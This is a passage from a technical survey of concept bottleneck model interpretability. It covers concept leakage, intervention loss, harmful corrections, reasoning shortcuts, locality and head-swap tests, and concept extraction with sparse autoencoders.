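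In CUB, the cleaned labels give every bird of a species the same concept values, so it is easy to calculate how much an incomplete concept set limits accuracy. Suppose the 200 species are equally common and have m different lists of values among them. A head that receives only the true values cannot distinguish species that share a list, so its accuracy is at most m/200. With all 112 concepts, every species has its own list and the limit is 100%. If a smaller set produced only 120 different lists, the limit would be 60%.

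Espinosa Zarlenga tested this by randomly keeping 7 of CUB's 28 attribute groups, which left 22 concepts. The test compared an independently trained CBM, the nearly leak-free reference, with a hybrid CBM, whose head receives both the concept scores and a side channel of extra, unlabelled activations.

| | Independent CBM | Hybrid CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the head | 22 concept scores | 22 concept scores and 500 unnamed activations |
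| Task accuracy | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Concept ROC-AUC (50 is chance, 100 is perfect) | 93.90 | 93.65 |

The hybrid model detected the concepts about as well and identified far more birds. Most of the gap probably comes from the missing concepts. Some may come from the training method, since independent training lowered accuracy by about four points in Koh and colleagues' experiments, even with the full concept set.

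Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that designers who insist on leak-free models have to accept inaccurate ones. A leaky model can still partly explain its answers with concepts that experts also use, and experts' own explanations are sometimes partial. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that a leak-free model can't fully explain its predictions either when the concept set is incomplete, and so sees no reason to prefer the less accurate model.

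That last point confuses two things an explanation can be about. A leak-free model with 22 concepts can't fully explain why a bird belongs to its species, but it can fully explain its own decision at the level of the head, because the head received only the 22 scores. The choice is between a complete account of an answer that is wrong more than half the time and a partial account of an answer that is usually right. A birdwatcher would sensibly choose the partial account. For a treatment decision, it might be better to have a leak-free system report every option that fits its readings and let a doctor choose among them.

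### Benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga doesn't defend all leakage. The paper calls leakage benign if it supplies what the concepts lack without interfering with the concepts themselves. To define this, it divides the representation of each concept i into a part C̄ᵢ, which an intervention replaces, and a residual part Rᵢ, which an intervention leaves alone. R stands for all the residual parts together. In the hybrid CBM, C̄ᵢ is the concept's score, and the 500 activations serve as a shared residual. Benign leakage has to meet two conditions:

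- **Sufficiency:** I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The residual contains everything that the image reveals about the answer beyond the true concept values.
- **Localization:** I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ), where the subscript −i means "all concepts except i". What a concept adds about the answer is available in the part that an intervention replaces.

In the cancer system, sufficiency would require the residual to contain the information about spread. Localization would require the information about grade to stay in the grade score, so that the head's output changes when a doctor corrects that score.

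To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term called the intervention loss, L_int, to the usual training loss. At each training step, the method replaces all the concept scores with their true values, leaves the residual as it is, runs the head, and penalizes wrong answers. True values contain no leaked information, so the head can get whatever else it needs only from the residual. The proof that this produces sufficiency is short, though it assumes that interventions replace only the concept part and that the head can represent the correct probabilities:

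1. The lowest value of L_int that any head can reach is H(Y | C, R), the uncertainty that remains given the true concepts and the residual.
2. This equals H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).
3. Training can't change H(Y | C), which depends only on the task and the concept set. Minimising L_int therefore means maximising I(Y; R | C), whose upper limit is I(Y; X | C).

For instance, in the majority vote with a missing third concept, the two listed concepts leave 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the answer. An unnamed unit that held the third concept would supply the missing 0.5 bits, and L_int could fall to zero.

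Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that localization emerges because neural networks favour simple solutions, even though the loss doesn't directly enforce it. If training keeps putting the true value of "crest" in one place, reading it there is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

The formula for localization also fits the idea imperfectly. In an ideal system for the majority vote, two concept scores are always right and an unnamed unit holds exactly the third concept. On the left side of the formula, the other two values are known, and a listed concept provides 0.5 bits about the answer because it decides the vote whenever the other two disagree. On the right side, the third concept is unknown, and the listed concept provides only 0.31 bits. The two sides therefore differ even though the system separates the information as cleanly as possible.

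### What shared weights show

Espinosa Zarlenga compared the linear heads of the hybrid model and a leak-free model to find out whether the two models use their concepts in the same way. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga counted how many of the five activations with the largest weights in one head were also in the other head's top five.

| Heads compared | Average overlap in the top five |
|---|---|
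| Two independent CBMs with different random seeds | 4.45 |
| Hybrid CBM trained with L_int, and an independent CBM | 4.31 |
| Hybrid CBM trained without L_int, and an independent CBM | 2.01 |

The intervention loss changed how the head used its concepts. Few of the top-ranked features were unnamed activations, even though these outnumbered the concepts by about 23 to 1. Given this evidence, Espinosa Zarlenga asks why anyone who calls the independent model interpretable should not also call the hybrid interpretable.

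One reason is that each species has a single set of weights, which can't reflect how an explanation applies to a particular bird. American crows and fish crows are both black all over, so a small vocabulary may give them the same concept values. In the invented scores below, the head would treat the two species alike if it received only the named concepts.

| Contribution to the score | American crow | Fish crow |
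|---|---|---|
| Five most heavily weighted concepts | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Other 17 concepts | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 500 unnamed activations | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| Total | 7.4 | 6.7 |

The system answers "American crow", and its top five concepts could exactly match those of a leak-free model. The unnamed activations provide only about 5% of the winning score, but they account for the whole margin over the fish crow. "American crow, because of the black wings" would be a reasonable explanation of why the system didn't choose a cardinal, but it is a false explanation of why the system preferred American crow to fish crow.

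Many small weights can also add up. If each of the 500 activations is either +1 or −1 and has a weight of 0.1, none of them will rank above a concept with a weight of 2. Their typical combined contribution is still about 2.2 if their signs are independent (0.1 × √500), and it would be 50 if they all had the same sign. A small weight on an unnamed activation also doesn't mean much by itself, because those activations have no fixed range. Multiplying them all by 10 and dividing their weights by 10 leaves every decision unchanged but moves the activations down the ranking.

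The accuracy figures roughly indicate how much the unnamed activations matter. The hybrid's accuracy is 25.7 points higher than the independent model's, so the hybrid must be right and the independent model wrong on at least 25.7% of the birds. These birds make up at least 35% of the hybrid's correct answers. The models have similar concept scores and similar top weights, so the unnamed activations are the most likely source of most of these extra successes. Leakage inside the hybrid's concept scores and differences among the remaining weights could also contribute.

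A more direct check would be to replace the 500 activations with their averages and count how many answers change, though the head may behave oddly on combinations it never saw in training. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) proposes the Sidechannel Independence Score, which measures this kind of dependence, and a training penalty based on it. It argues that maximizing a model's use of its concepts is a weaker requirement than reducing its reliance on the side channel. With the crows, for example, the head uses the named concepts heavily but still needs the side channel to choose.

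Espinosa Zarlenga's own experiments suggest that L_int doesn't always restrict the side channel enough. On a dataset of 717 scene types with only about 20 images each, training also switched off a random 75% of the unnamed activations at each step. This was meant to stop the model from memorising images through those activations and to make the head rely more on the concepts.

### What good intervention results show

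Much of the case for benign leakage rests on interventions. With all 112 CUB concepts, every leaky design that Espinosa Zarlenga tested became more accurate as its concepts were corrected. With only 22 concepts, several designs stopped improving, but adding L_int restored the benefit. After several corrections, the hybrid model was more accurate than the independent CBM with every concept corrected. Espinosa Zarlenga takes this as a sign that the hybrid probably leaks, and argues that a model can leak and still benefit from interventions.

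Parisini and colleagues regard poor intervention results as proof of leakage but warn that good results don't show its absence. In the hybrid model, for example, a correction overwrites a concept score but leaves the 500 activations unchanged, so the model still uses whatever information they contain during the test.

Leakage inside the scores is easier to detect because corrections delete it. Espinosa Zarlenga trained models on AwA2 with only 9 of its 85 attributes. Before any correction, jointly trained CBMs with no side channel were more accurate than independent ones because of L_int, but their accuracy fell when corrections began. Intervention tests are therefore least sensitive to the kind of leakage that counts as benign under the definition.

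Using L_int also means training a model on the same kind of test later used to evaluate it. Espinosa Zarlenga applied the loss to an otherwise opaque network, treating 22 of its internal units as concept scores without training them to match the concepts. Correcting these units improved the network's answers. The units also came to track their assigned concepts to some extent, with a mean ROC-AUC of 80.8, which supports the hypothesis about localization. But the 22 units didn't form a bottleneck, because information could also reach the decision through other units. The improvement shows that the network could use true concept values when it received them, which is useful for anyone who wants to correct it but is weak evidence about what drove the uncorrected decision.

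Good results may not carry over to new conditions either. Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that leakage can severely weaken interventions when the inputs differ from the training data, a problem that *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) examined earlier. A low leakage score alone doesn't show that a model uses its concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues measured a concept-task leakage of only 0.0017 for the ECBM, which bypasses its concepts until someone intervenes, compared with 0.0523 for a standard CBM.

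### When a true correction makes the answer worse

In a follow-up study, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), including Espinosa Zarlenga, found a gap in the theory. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* proves that a system can satisfy localization exactly, come arbitrarily close to sufficiency, and still perform worse when someone corrects a concept.

The cancer system can illustrate their construction. Let the correct urgency score be grade + 3 × spread, where grade and spread are each 0 or 1. The system has a grade reading and one unnamed unit, which is 1 when the spread differs from the *predicted* grade and 0 when they match. The head computes the spread by comparing the unit with the grade reading. Suppose a patient has a high-grade tumour that has spread, so the correct score is 4, but the extractor predicts a low grade.

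| | Grade reading | Unnamed unit | Spread inferred by the head | Urgency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| After the correction | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When the doctor enters the true grade, the system stops treating the cancer as having spread, and the error in its score grows from 1 to 3. If the extractor misreads 1% of grades, correcting them raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 0.09, even though the sufficiency gap is only 0.08 bits. Giving the spread a larger weight can make this error arbitrarily large. The share of wrong scores stays at 1%, so in this construction corrections make errors larger but not more common.

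The theorem shows that the two conditions alone don't make corrections safe. Espinosa Zarlenga's paper had already said so, explaining that the result also depends on how the head uses its input. A linear head couldn't perform the comparison in the example, but corrections can still increase the loss with linear heads. In Verghese and colleagues' tests on artificial data, which used linear heads without L_int or any similar safeguard, 84% of the possible orders of correction at some point raised the average loss above its level before any intervention.

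On CUB, they trained hybrid models on 80 different sets of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts in each set in 512 random orders. L_int worked as designed, since correcting all 50 concepts lowered the average loss by 0.0019 with it and raised the loss by 0.0198 without it. But even with L_int, 91.2% of the orders passed through a harmful point before all the concepts were corrected. People will rarely check all 50 concepts, so they will usually stop at an intermediate point.

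Verghese and colleagues therefore added a second penalty, which applies whenever correcting one more concept raises the loss. It reduced the share of harmful correction orders to 51.4%, while task accuracy stayed at about 78%. The average worst increase in loss during correction fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004, so the remaining harm was frequent but small. Harm was greater where the concept set left more of the task unexplained.

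Some of this harm can occur without leakage. If two misreadings cancel in the head's total, correcting one leaves the other uncancelled. Verghese and colleagues also note that correcting one of several related concepts can give the head a combination that was absent from its training data. A harmful correction is therefore a reason to investigate a system, but an incomplete vocabulary is only one of several possible causes.

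### How an incomplete explanation becomes a false one

An incomplete explanation leaves out some of the reasons for a decision. It becomes false if it presents the remaining reasons as sufficient, or if it credits a named concept with the effect of something else. By this standard, the hybrid CBM's explanations can be true, but a list of its five strongest concepts with no further comment would often be false. To avoid that, a system with a linear head would have to disclose three things:

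1. **The size of the unnamed contribution in this case.** The system can add up the contributions of the unnamed activations, subtract their average over the training images, and show the result as a separate row. Without a baseline such as the average, the figure would be arbitrary, because a constant could move between this row and the head's fixed term without changing any decision.
2. **Whether that contribution changed the answer.** The crow example needs this because the unnamed row is small. The system should also report which species would have won with the unnamed part at its average.
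3. **How much each named score leaks.** The other disclosures are of little use if "grade" partly measures spread, because the row for grade then has the wrong name.

When leakage is inside a score, the system could split the score's contribution into the part the concept accounts for and the remainder. If high-grade tumours with and without spread are equally common, their average grade score is 0.75. The chemotherapy patient's score of 0.9 is then 0.75 from the high grade plus 0.15 from something other than the grade. The head requires more than 0.8, so the grade alone wouldn't have led to chemotherapy. The split doesn't identify the source of the extra 0.15, which might be the extractor's legitimate confidence in an especially clear image.

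The user also can't tell from a row for unnamed information whether that information is medically relevant. *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin, 2025) uses "leakage" for any case in which relevant information doesn't support the decision, and proposes a measure of how much irrelevant concepts contribute. A doctor who sees "high grade +1, unnamed information +3" knows that most of the recommendation comes from information nobody can check, and may reasonably decide not to follow it.

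Concept embedding models don't allow even this much accounting, because the concept and the extra information may be mixed throughout each vector. In the 2025 version of their study, Parisini and colleagues wrote that this cast "serious doubt" on whether such models are interpretable. In the abstract of the 2026 version, they describe the concept-task leakage in these models as "present by design". Even if the leakage is intentional, a concept's name describes only part of what its vector contributes.

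## Concepts that track something other than their names

An extractor that relies on a spurious cue can still have high concept accuracy. For example, if most crested birds in a dataset also have thick bills, a "crest" detector may respond to bills instead. The explanation "cardinal, because of the crest" then describes the bird correctly and matches the classification head's calculation, but the crest did not influence the decision.

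### Where a detector looks

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2025), Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues check which part of an image a concept score depends on. They define a concept's local region as a minimal set of input features that is enough to predict it. For tail colour, that would be the pixels showing the tail. A detector respects locality if changes outside the region do not change its score. Margeloiu and colleagues had already examined this in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), using saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a score. They found that the marked pixels did not correspond to anything meaningful about the concept.

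Saliency maps can be fragile, so Raman and colleagues change the input instead. They use three tests:

- **Adversarial changes:** a search finds the alteration outside the concept's region that moves its score the most.
- **Natural changes:** among images where the concept has the same true value, they look for the one whose score differs most.
- **Masking:** they black out the concept's own region, then the regions of unrelated concepts, and compare the effects.

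The first test used pictures in which each position holds a triangle or a square, chosen independently, so no shape is a clue to its neighbour. The detectors identified every concept correctly. Yet the search could find changes to the rest of the picture that shifted their scores by at least 0.4 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by more than 0.9 for detectors with seven layers. This is a harsh test, because engineered changes can mislead many neural networks. It shows that the rest of the picture can influence the score, but not that the detector normally relies on it. The same seven-layer detector did much better when tested with masking. The table shows the average change in a concept's score.

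| Images | Model | Own region masked | Unrelated region masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangles and squares | Standard CBM | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Triangles and squares | CEM | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Triangles and squares | ProbCBM | 0.384 | 0.329 |
| CUB | Standard CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB | CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CUB | ProbCBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| COCO (everyday scenes) | Standard CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
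| COCO (everyday scenes) | CEM | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO (everyday scenes) | ProbCBM | 0.024 | 0.008 |

The 0.500 in the first row is what a good detector should produce. A masked square and a masked triangle look the same, so the detector gives both the same score, s. Its error is 1 − s for one shape and s for the other, for an average of 0.5.

On CUB, blacking out a bird's tail affected the model's tail scores hardly more than blacking out another part did. Raman and colleagues conclude that the model predicts the tail's colour from the head and body. CUB's species-level labels probably encourage this, because a detector that relied only on the tail would be penalised in training whenever the tail was out of view.

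Raman and colleagues recommend CEMs and ProbCBMs as a partial remedy, but their figures give this limited support. On CUB, both designs react less than the standard CBM to masking any part of the image, including the right part. On the artificial shapes, they react far more than the standard CBM to masking unrelated regions. Only the ProbCBM on COCO has a clearly better ratio between the effect of masking the right part and that of masking unrelated regions.

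More varied training data looks more promising. When the training set contained half of the available concept combinations instead of a quarter, the natural-change measure fell to 0.06 on the artificial shapes and 0.14 on the photographs. But this measure includes some differences unrelated to location, because two crested birds also differ in their crests.

Raman and colleagues also prove that correlated concepts make it possible to score well without looking. Suppose an extractor reads some concepts perfectly, and s of their values are clues to another concept. When a clue is present, the other concept has the value it suggests with probability at least 1 − a, and each clue is present with probability at least b. A detector that uses only the clues can then have an error of at most

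a + (1 − b)ˢ.

The second term is the chance that no clue is present, if the clues occur independently. With a = 0.01, b = 0.5 and six clues, the bound is about 2.6%. Koh and colleagues' extractors got about 3% of concepts wrong on CUB, so concept accuracy at that level can't rule out a detector that makes no use of the part it is named after. The theorem shows only that such a detector exists, not that training will produce it.

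### Right answers from reversed concepts

A detector can also use the right part of an image and still output the wrong concept value. For example, a model might predict from photographs of two wall switches whether the lamp they both control is on. The lamp is on when exactly one switch is up. Concept A is "left switch up" and concept B is "right switch up". The training data record only whether the lamp was on, not the switch positions, and the head applies a fixed rule that outputs "on" if exactly one of A and B is true. Now suppose the extractor reads "up" as "down" and "down" as "up".

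| True A, B | Lamp | Reported A, B | Answer from the reported values |
|---|---|---|---|
| down, down | off | up, up | off |
| down, up | on | up, down | on |
| up, down | on | down, up | on |
| up, up | off | down, down | off |

All the answers are right even though all the concept readings are wrong. Collecting more photographs of the same kind would not help, because the table already covers every possible case.

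*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) calls this a reasoning shortcut. The paper studies neuro-symbolic systems, which combine a trained extractor with a head that follows given logical rules. The extractor is usually trained without concept labels. The paper defines an extractor as having learned a shortcut if it fits the training answers as well as any extractor could but its concepts do not match the true ones.

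They also show how to count the shortcuts a task allows. The count assumes that the image determines the true concept values and that those values determine a single answer. It also assumes that the concept set is the right one. Let g be a combination of true values, α(g) the combination that the extractor reports for it, and β the rule in the head. An extractor fits the data perfectly if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data.

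The number of shortcuts is the number of maps α that satisfy this, minus one for the correct map. If training covers every combination and the extractor can learn any map, the calculation is short:

1. Group the combinations by their answer. For the lamp, "off" has two (both down, both up) and "on" has two.
2. The extractor may report any member of a group for any other member, because the answer stays the same. Two combinations with two choices each give 2² = 4 possibilities per group.
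3. Multiply across groups. The lamp allows 4 × 4 = 16 maps, of which 15 are shortcuts, as Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) also find for this rule in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*.

If n combinations lead to the same answer, that answer contributes a factor of nⁿ to the number of maps, so the number grows very fast. With three concepts and the question "is an odd number of them true?", there are 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 maps. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. The lamp rule has such a symmetry, because reversing both switches doesn't change the answer.

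In the 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues trained 30 well-fitting models on the three-concept question with each of three methods, and all 90 learned a shortcut, although a task that allows shortcuts doesn't force a system to learn one. No model learned a shortcut when one shared detector read the three concepts one at a time. If that detector reversed every concept, the model would answer incorrectly, because reversing three values changes whether the number of true concepts is odd or even.

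### What removes shortcuts

The formulas in the 2023 paper let us compare remedies on the lamp. The last column assumes that each reading can depend only on its own switch.

| Added to the training answers | Shortcuts, any map allowed | Shortcuts, one switch per reading |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 1 |
| A requirement that the readings suffice to reconstruct the picture | 3 | 1 |
| Concept labels for one of the four combinations | 7 | 0 |
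| Concept labels for all four combinations | 0 | 0 |
| A second task: "is at least one switch up?" | 3 | 0 |

Limiting the architecture removes 14 of the 15 shortcuts but leaves the full reversal. Reconstruction can't remove it either, because reversed readings contain as much information about the picture as correct ones. A single labelled combination exposes the reversal, but only if the architecture has already excluded the other 14 shortcuts. The second task rules out the reversal because it has different answers for both switches down and both switches up.

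Marconato and colleagues found that extra tasks also helped with handwritten digits. A system trained only on the pairs (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3), with their sums 1, 2 and 4, could read 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4 and still get all three sums right. The same misreading would give a wrong product, since 0 × 2 is 0 but 1 × 1 is 1. For a system called DeepProbLog, the F1 score for concepts was 0% after training on sums alone, 37.6% after training on products alone, and 99.8% after training on both.

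Ruling out shortcuts in theory doesn't guarantee that training will find the correct concepts. Another test used the sums of 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs for training, with a shared detector reading each digit separately. Labels for the digits 4 and 9 should have been enough to identify all the others, because the known sums then determine them one by one. Yet the three methods reached concept F1 scores of only 0.1%, 21.5% and 0.2%. Adding a penalty that encourages a system to use all the digits raised the scores to 88.0%, 41.5% and 98.6%. The reasoning about labels applies only to the best possible fit, and training can fall short of that fit or give the labels too little weight.

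The problem also appears in real photographs. Marconato and colleagues tested driving scenes with 21 concepts and four actions, such as stopping or turning left. If the rule is to stop for a pedestrian or a red light, an extractor can confuse the two and still give the right answer. The confusion does no harm until someone reuses the extractor in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency. For the whole task, their formula gives about 10⁹⁰³ possible maps, though a real network could learn only a tiny fraction of these. DeepProbLog's F1 score was 71.4% for the actions and 39.4% for the concepts. With concept labels, the concept score rose to 60.5% and the action score fell to 68.2%.

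### When the head learns as well

The head of a CBM usually learns its rule from data, which gives the system a second way to go wrong. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to this case. On a small version of a task where the model must decide whether two digits have an odd sum, there are 64 shortcuts when the head is fixed and about 100,000 when it can learn. Most of the extra ones differ only in how the head would treat readings that the extractor never produces. If shortcuts that differ only in this way are counted as one, about 127 remain.

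Their main theorem states when training on answers alone recovers the intended concepts and rule. It needs the following assumptions:

1. The input determines the true concept values.
2. The true concept values determine the answer.
3. The head never gains confidence from hedging. If two sets of readings lead to different answers, a mixture of the two must not make the head surer of its answer than the better of them would.
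4. No shortcut exists in which the extractor and the head each follow a fixed map.

Then every CBM that fits the answers as well as possible has the intended concepts and rule. The third assumption is there because an extractor can also mix shortcuts, for example by reporting "pedestrian" and "red light" with probability one half each. If the head gains nothing from mixtures, ruling out the unmixed shortcuts also rules out the mixed ones. Not every CBM meets this assumption, but Bortolotti and colleagues show that several common designs do. The theorem also assumes that the extractor and head can learn any function, and that there is enough data to find the best fit.

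"Intended" has a weaker meaning here than usual. Because the units have no names during training, Bortolotti and colleagues count a system as correct if its concepts match the true ones after reordering and a reversible change to each, such as swapping "yes" and "no", as long as the head undoes these changes. The reversed switches pass this test because the lamp rule works equally well on reversed values. The theorem can guarantee that some unit tracks the left switch, but not that a high score means "up". To attach the right name, someone still has to compare the unit with labelled examples.

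Concept labels alone may not be enough when the head also learns. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a CBM on digit pairs whose first digit was odd or whose digits were both even, then tested it on pairs with an even digit followed by an odd one. The model can use a shortcut in which the extractor outputs only whether each digit is odd and the head subtracts the second value from the first. This gives the right answer on all the training pairs but −1 on the test pairs.

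| Supervision in addition to the answers | F1 score, familiar pairs | F1 score, new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Correct rule taught to the head | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| All concept labels | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The extractor learns to read the digits from the labels, but the head does not learn from them how to handle unseen combinations. Even when the head was taught the rule, the extractor still learned the wrong concepts.

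### Swapping heads between systems

An extractor and a head that are trained together can come to use concept scores in ways that don't match the concepts' names. If the extractor starts giving blue objects a high "red" score, the head can learn to treat that score as a sign of blue, and the two will work well as long as they are used together. Researchers call this co-adaptation. It can involve leakage, but merely swapping "red" and "blue" adds no information to either score.

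Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, look for private codes by connecting the extractor of one CBM to the head of another. The CBMs share the same concept names but start training from different random initializations. If both models use the names in the same way, accuracy should hardly change after the swap. They tried this with five jointly trained models on CUB and five on artificial images of coloured shapes. As before, λ is the weight that training gives to concept accuracy.

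| Task | λ | Accuracy with own head | Accuracy with another head | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 1 | 70.7% | 70.2% | 95.7% |
| Coloured shapes | 1 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.5% |
| Coloured shapes | 0.1 | 100.0% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| Coloured shapes | 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

The shapes task has five classes, so guessing would give about 20% accuracy. At λ = 0.01, each system was close to perfectly accurate on its own but useless to the others. Results for individual pairs varied widely (standard deviation 24.5 points), which the researchers attribute to a few codes matching by chance.

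Their remedy is to train one extractor with five heads at once and hide a random fifth of the concepts from each head, so that the extractor can't develop an encoding that works with only one head. At λ = 0.1, this raised accuracy with another system's head from 26.1% to 48.6%. At λ = 0.01, accuracy reached only 27.1%. Giving the concept labels full weight worked much better than either.

Extractors with good average results can still disagree about a particular bird. For one photograph of a groove-billed ani, two of the five CUB extractors predicted grey legs with near certainty, two predicted the opposite with near certainty, and the fifth was inconclusive. The system misclassified the bird as a shiny cowbird, another all-dark species.

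Swapping heads needs no concept labels and no known rule from concepts to classes, which an oracle head would require. But it detects only codes that differ between systems. Reversed switches would pass, because a head that has learned the lamp rule works with both codes. Five extractors would also pass if they had all learned the same substitute from the same data. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez mention a dataset in which "wings" always appear against a blue background, so even an extractor trained on concept labels may use the background. The CUB models had the same species-level labels and pretrained starting point, so they could easily have learned the same indirect clues. Their near-perfect interchangeability is therefore compatible with Raman and colleagues' finding that a bird's tail hardly affects its tail scores.

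In a 2025 overview, Marconato and colleagues suggest a related check: training several extractors and comparing their readings directly. This would expose the reversed switches if some extractors had learned the correct code. Without shortcuts, extractors that fit the answers perfectly must agree, so disagreement between them is a warning. Agreement is much weaker evidence that there are no shortcuts, since the extractors may all have found the same one.

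### What makes a detector a detector of crests

These tests rest on different ideas of what gives a concept score its meaning. To compare them, suppose that every crested bird in a dataset sits at a feeder and no crestless bird does. The unit named "crest" returns a high score whenever the picture contains a feeder, whatever the bird looks like.

| What makes a unit a crest detector | Test | Does the feeder detector pass? |
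|---|---|---|
| Its score correlates with crests in the data | Concept accuracy | Yes, perfectly |
| Crests cause its score to rise | Edit the crest out and leave the rest unchanged | No |
| Its score depends on the right part of the picture | Mask the crest, then the background | No |
| The head uses its score as evidence of a crest | Inspect the weights or swap the heads | Yes |

Correlation with crests isn't enough to make the score represent crests, because the score correlates just as well with feeders, and the data give no reason to prefer one name over the other. Concept alignment has the same problem. If crested birds sat at feeders wherever people used the system, the unit would count as aligned, even though the explanation "because of the crest" would be false for every bird.

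How the head uses a score doesn't show what the score tracks either. It shows the score's role in the decision, but two quite different properties can play the same role. A head that learns from this unit will give it a positive weight for cardinals, just as it would for a real crest detector. The same is true of the reversed switches, where the head applies the correct rule to the wrong values.

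The location test handles the feeder case correctly but is too lenient in others. A detector that responds to any red patch on top of the head passes because it uses the right region, even though it would mistake a red cap for a crest. The reversed switches also pass. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot assess properties that involve the whole picture, because no pixels then lie outside the concept's region.

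The causal answer does better. It rules out the feeder detector, because removing the crest doesn't change the detector's score. It also rules out the reversed switches if the test also requires the right direction, because moving a switch up lowers its score. But a causal link to crests isn't enough. A tuft of leaves behind the bird's head might also raise the score, so the detector's score also has to stay low for things that only resemble a crest.

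A unit that infers a hidden crest from the rest of the bird fails the causal test, even when its output is correct. Such a unit can be useful for describing the bird, but it can't support an explanation that cites the crest. A birdwatcher who sees only a cardinal's bill and black mask will correctly say that the bird has a crest, and most people would accept that judgement even though the crest did not cause it. They would object if the birdwatcher then gave the crest as the reason for calling the bird a cardinal, because the birdwatcher inferred the crest from the bird being a cardinal.

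The criteria that Ayonrinde and Jaburi take from Harding combine several of these ideas. On this dataset, the feeder detector meets the first two, because it carries information about crests and the head uses that information. The third, that the score can also misrepresent crests, is harder to apply. When a tanager visits a feeder, the high score is an error if the unit represents crests, but correct if it represents feeders. Calling the score an error therefore requires deciding what it is supposed to mean, which depends on the people who chose the name and labelled the examples, not on the network alone.

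How to test whether a detector meets the standard set by its name therefore depends on what people want from the score. Someone who only needs to sort these photographs can rely on the correlation. Someone who reads "because of the crest" will expect the score to change if the crest disappears, so an explanation needs the causal test. When the correlation is perfect, the original test photographs can't be used for this, and the designer needs pictures that break the pattern, such as tanagers at feeders and cardinals in trees, or edited copies with the crest removed. A few dozen of these would reveal more than another thousand photographs from the original collection.

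## Concepts found in the network instead of supplied by people

Most of the failures described so far begin with a list of concepts that people wrote before training. In unsupervised concept extraction, researchers instead look for recurring patterns in a trained network's activations, then work out what each pattern means. Nobody has to label crests in advance, and the search can find patterns that no one would have thought to list.

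### Factoring the activations

The main methods all solve versions of one problem, as Fel, Boutin and colleagues showed in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023). Run a set of images through the network and write each image's activations at one layer as a row of a matrix A. Then look for a matrix V, whose columns are concept directions, and a matrix U, which records how much of each concept each image contains, so that UVᵀ comes as close as possible to A. The objective is to minimise

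‖A − UVᵀ‖²,

the sum of the squared differences between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The methods differ in what they allow U and V to be.

| Technique | Constraint | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| K-means (used by the method ACE) | each row of U picks exactly one concept | an image segment can't be a mixture of concepts |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | concept directions are at right angles | best reconstruction, but it can miss whatever all the images share |
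| Non-negative matrix factorization (ICE, CRAFT) | no negative numbers in U or V | concepts can only add up, which favours parts of objects |
| Sparse autoencoder | a small network computes U, with few non-zero entries per row | works on very large collections |

If every picture of a dog shows its head, PCA may not find a "dog head" concept, because the head doesn't contribute to the differences between pictures. On one standard network, PCA had the lowest reconstruction error (0.54, against 0.57 for non-negative factorization and 0.66 for K-means), but its concepts changed the most when Fel and colleagues extracted them from different subsets of the images. The designer has to choose a constraint, which partly determines what can count as a concept.

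Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have become the usual choice for language models. An encoder turns the activations x into a long list of non-negative numbers z, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activations as x̂, a weighted sum of learned directions. Training minimises

E[ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁ ],

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the entries of z, and λ sets how strongly training discourages using many of them. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries. Each entry with its direction is called a feature. The idea behind SAEs is that networks store more concepts than they have activations by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few at a time.

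*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) points out that concept bottleneck models (CBMs) and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) both describe an activation through non-negative concept scores, each tied to a direction. A CBM learns these directions from labels, while an SAE learns them by trying to reconstruct the activations.

### How many concepts to look for

People also have to choose how many features an SAE has, and that choice changes what the features represent. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and one for each shape. A larger one might learn nine, one for each combination, because the sparsity penalty favours that solution.

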